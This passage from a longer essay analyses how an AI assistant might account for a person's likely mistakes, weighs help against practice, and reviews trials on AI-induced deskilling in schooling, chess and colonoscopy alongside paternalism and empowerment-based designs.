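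An adviser can also recommend a whole plan. Someone who hears "go right, then right again" may remember the second step, even if they would have chosen at random without the advice. The relevant $Q^H$ is then the value for a person who has heard the plan, which may be much higher than for someone who hasn't. Securitism fits this case well, because the value depends on whether a decision made now would last until the second move.

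One drawback of possibilism is that, on that view, a friend who tells Procrastinate he ought to decline is saying something false for Procrastinate's own good. An assistant can avoid this by advising him to accept only if he will write the review.

### The value of practice

So far the person's policy has stayed the same. But people learn from hard situations, and an assistant that steers them away from those situations denies them practice. Suppose the person in the two-turn example needs only one visit to $s_2$ to learn to choose correctly there 90% of the time. During that visit they still toss a coin, so going right returns 0 on average instead of the 0.5 from going left. In later rounds going right is worth 0.8, a gain of 0.3 per round. With $n$ later rounds, the override gain of the first visit is

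$$\Delta^H(s_0,\text{right}) = 0.3n - 0.5,$$

which is positive from the second later round onwards. This assumes that the person goes right at $s_0$ from then on. Someone who returns to their old habit of going left gets nothing from the lesson.

The calculation changes if learning is uncertain or if the assistant could have made both moves itself:

| Situation | Cost of the visit | Average gain per later unaided round | Rounds needed |
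|---|---|---|---|
| Person would otherwise go left, and always learns | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Person would otherwise go left, and learns one time in four | 0.5 | 0.075 | 7 |
| Assistant would otherwise make both moves, and the person always learns | 1 | 0.3 | 4 |

The second row assumes that the person goes right later only if they have learned. Practice gives up more reward when the alternative is full assistance, and it increases reward only in rounds without the assistant. If the assistant will never leave, reward alone gives it no reason to teach.

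If the state includes the person's skill, the policy is fixed again and $Q^H$ counts the benefit of practice, so this requires no new theory. But most estimates stop too early to include that benefit. The chess values that Narayanan and colleagues used end with the current game, so they leave out any improvement in later games. The researchers acknowledge that their "greedy" strategy may keep learners from situations they need to encounter, and they leave the balance between help and practice to future work.

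Optimal values are no better here, because they are calculated as if the person makes no mistakes and so has nothing to learn. Possibilism has the same weakness. In a case from Timmerman and Swenson (2019), Apathetic Andy will give to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer. Under possibilism, he may play video games instead, since he could still give tomorrow. Under actualism, he should read, because the theory takes into account how what he does tonight will change him.

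### What happens when AI help ends

People may do badly after help ends for several reasons. They may have come to rely on it and stopped trying, even though they still have the skill. They may have lost skill, so that they now do worse than they once did alone. Or they may have missed out on learning, and improved less than they would have with more practice. Researchers have to compare people with their earlier selves to detect lost skill, and with a similar group that practised without the help to detect missed learning.

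In the best-known school trial, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students AI help during mathematics practice and measured the learning they missed. Unrestricted help improved their practice work but lowered their later unaided exam performance by 17% compared with students who had no AI, according to an index entry for *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. A tutor designed to support students' own work did much less harm. It essentially eliminated the harm according to the index entry, but Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, say that it did so partially.

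Liu and colleagues ran their own randomised experiments with fraction problems. One group worked with GPT-5, which had the solutions and would give them on request. The researchers then removed it without warning and set everyone three more problems. The table shows results for the people who passed each experiment's checks:

| | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
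|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2 (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the harm. It excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, and the AI helped weak participants pass that test. The second experiment used a pretest without AI help, so its smaller difference in solving is more credible. Its difference in skipping was not statistically significant.

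In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 89% for those who had not used it. The three groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Participants also earned the same whether they solved or skipped problems, so after about ten minutes of easy answers, some may simply not have wanted to do fractions. That kind of reliance may fade quickly. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that neither this study nor the school trial establishes a lasting loss of skill.

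A longer experiment in chess is closer to the problem of overrides. Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani had more than 200 chess-club students train on a platform for 12 weeks. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* explains that the platform told every student when a position contained an important opportunity, without revealing the move. In half of the experiment, students also had a button that showed the best move. Performance rose by 30% for students with the button and 64% for those without it. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, students with the button were using it every three or four moves by the end, and the gap was still there weeks later.

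This is good evidence of missed learning, but not of lost skill, since both groups improved. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, adds that both groups learned more than club members who had not taken part. Students with the button played 24% fewer training games, so some of the gap may come from playing less. For an assistant, the alerts are the most useful part of the design because they come when an override might gain a lot, but leave the player to find the move.

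The timing of feedback matters too. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert analyzed data on 52,000 online chess players. They found that players played better after AI feedback on their failures and worse after feedback on their successes, but were far more likely to ask for feedback after a success.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after access to AI, and varied the cost of asking for help. People asked more often when the cost was lower. Those who had asked for help did worse afterwards, and predictions based on their assisted results were too high. An assistant that estimates $V^H$ from records of assisted work will overestimate it in the same way. People who made more independent effort gained more ability, but the experiment did not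 assign them to make that effort, so it may not have caused the gains.

The most direct evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). However, the patients in the two periods differed, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The review *Augmentation or erosion* found no other direct evidence that AI had reduced clinicians' skills.

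A larger Norwegian trial did not find a decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
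| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they had AI was significant. After adjustment for which doctor did each examination, their results after AI were almost the same as before it, with no sign that they had gained or lost skill. That result is less certain because some of them did very few examinations in the last phase. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure for adenomas was 0.69. If the two measures move together, the Norwegian data rule out a decline as large as the Polish one, at least for these six doctors. However, the Polish centres were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

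Longer observational studies are more worrying but harder to interpret. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports that six months after students first used AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their closed-book exam scores had fallen by 20%. The effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear in full. Students self-reported when they had started using AI, and the estimates depend on the assumption that users and non-users would have followed similar trends without it.

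Together, the trials indicate that people probably learn less when they can get answers on demand. The evidence that they lose skills they already had is much weaker. None of these studies tested an assistant that chooses actions by $Q^H$. Such an assistant might do more harm by keeping people away from difficulties, or less by acting rarely.

### Paternalism and dependence

A person may reasonably object to an assistant that expects them to fail. The assistant may choose the easy route without saying why, and so decide for them how ambitious to be. Its forecast can also go uncorrected, because an assistant that never lets someone reach $s_2$ cannot discover that they have learned to choose correctly there, and it will keep sending them left.

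But advice based on optimal play also makes a choice for the person, and someone who follows only part of it can end up worse off than with no advice. In the chess study, weaker players also did worse with Stockfish's moves than with moves chosen for players like them. If a person would want the assistant to account for their likely mistakes, ignoring those mistakes does not seem respectful.

Much of the objection is to overriding people or hiding information from them, and it applies equally to a Stockfish override. An assistant that only advises can tell the person that going right is better if they go right again, and that people with their record do so half the time. The person can then decide whether to take the risk, practise first or go left. Hearing this may also change what they do at $s_2$, so the assistant should update its estimate afterwards.

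However, more control is not always better for the person. Some of the chess students told interviewers that the button would hurt their learning, but they pressed it anyway. Glessmer reports that 40% of the students with the button chose no tips at all when asked what training they would like in future. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how such an option can do harm. If the easy way out is tempting and resisting it takes effort, AI can make a researcher worse off even if they never use it. In other cases in the model, AI increases the skill people acquire.

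The students' answers suggest a compromise in which people choose in advance how much help they can get later. Someone preparing for a tournament might ask for alerts only, while someone who wants to win tonight's game might ask for moves. It is hard for users to call a limit paternalistic when they set it themselves, although they may regret it during a difficult game.

Letting people make mistakes so that they can learn works less well when the mistakes endanger others. A patient has little reason to accept a missed growth so that a doctor can practise, and the doctor could practise at less risk on a simulator or with a second examiner.

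### Maximising a person's influence

Myers and colleagues (2024) instead propose an assistant that tries to increase the person's influence over what happens next, without inferring a reward or judging what is good for the person. Researchers call this influence "empowerment" and usually measure it by mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. A person who can bring about either of two outcomes at will has one bit of influence.

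An assistant that tries to keep a person's options open can avoid the difficulties of inferring their reward. For example, it can open doors for someone without knowing which room they want to enter. It also has a reason to leave decisions to the person, whereas an assistant that maximises reward will take over whenever it expects to do better than they would.

In the two-turn example, going left ends the task and leaves the person with no influence. Going right gives them one bit of influence, because the two moves at $s_2$ lead to different outcomes. An assistant that maximises the influence available after the first move therefore sends everyone right, including the person who will toss a coin and would have been better off going left.

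The assistant could instead measure the influence of the moves the person actually makes, but then random behaviour scores well. The last column below uses a third measure, how much the outcome reveals about the person's goal. It assumes that the prize is equally likely to be on either side and only the person knows where it is.

| Chance of choosing correctly at $s_2$ | Influence available | Influence of moves actually made | Influence of the person's goal |
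|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 90% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Only the last measure rises with skill. To use it, the assistant needs a list of possible goals and a model of how the person pursues them, which brings back much of the problem that empowerment was meant to avoid.

Influence also doesn't measure how much outcomes matter. A chess player's choice barely affects the result in a position where every sensible move wins, but it decides the result in a sharp position where one move wins and the rest lose. An assistant that maximised the player's influence over the result would prefer the sharp position, while for most players $Q^H$ would be higher in the easy one. Giving one person more control can also leave others who share the same space with less.

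Empowerment alone does not prevent dependence either. A machine that carries out every instruction gives its user great influence while it is running, but once it stops, the user may have less influence than they had before using it. To give the assistant a reason to teach, its designers would have to count the person's influence after the help ends.
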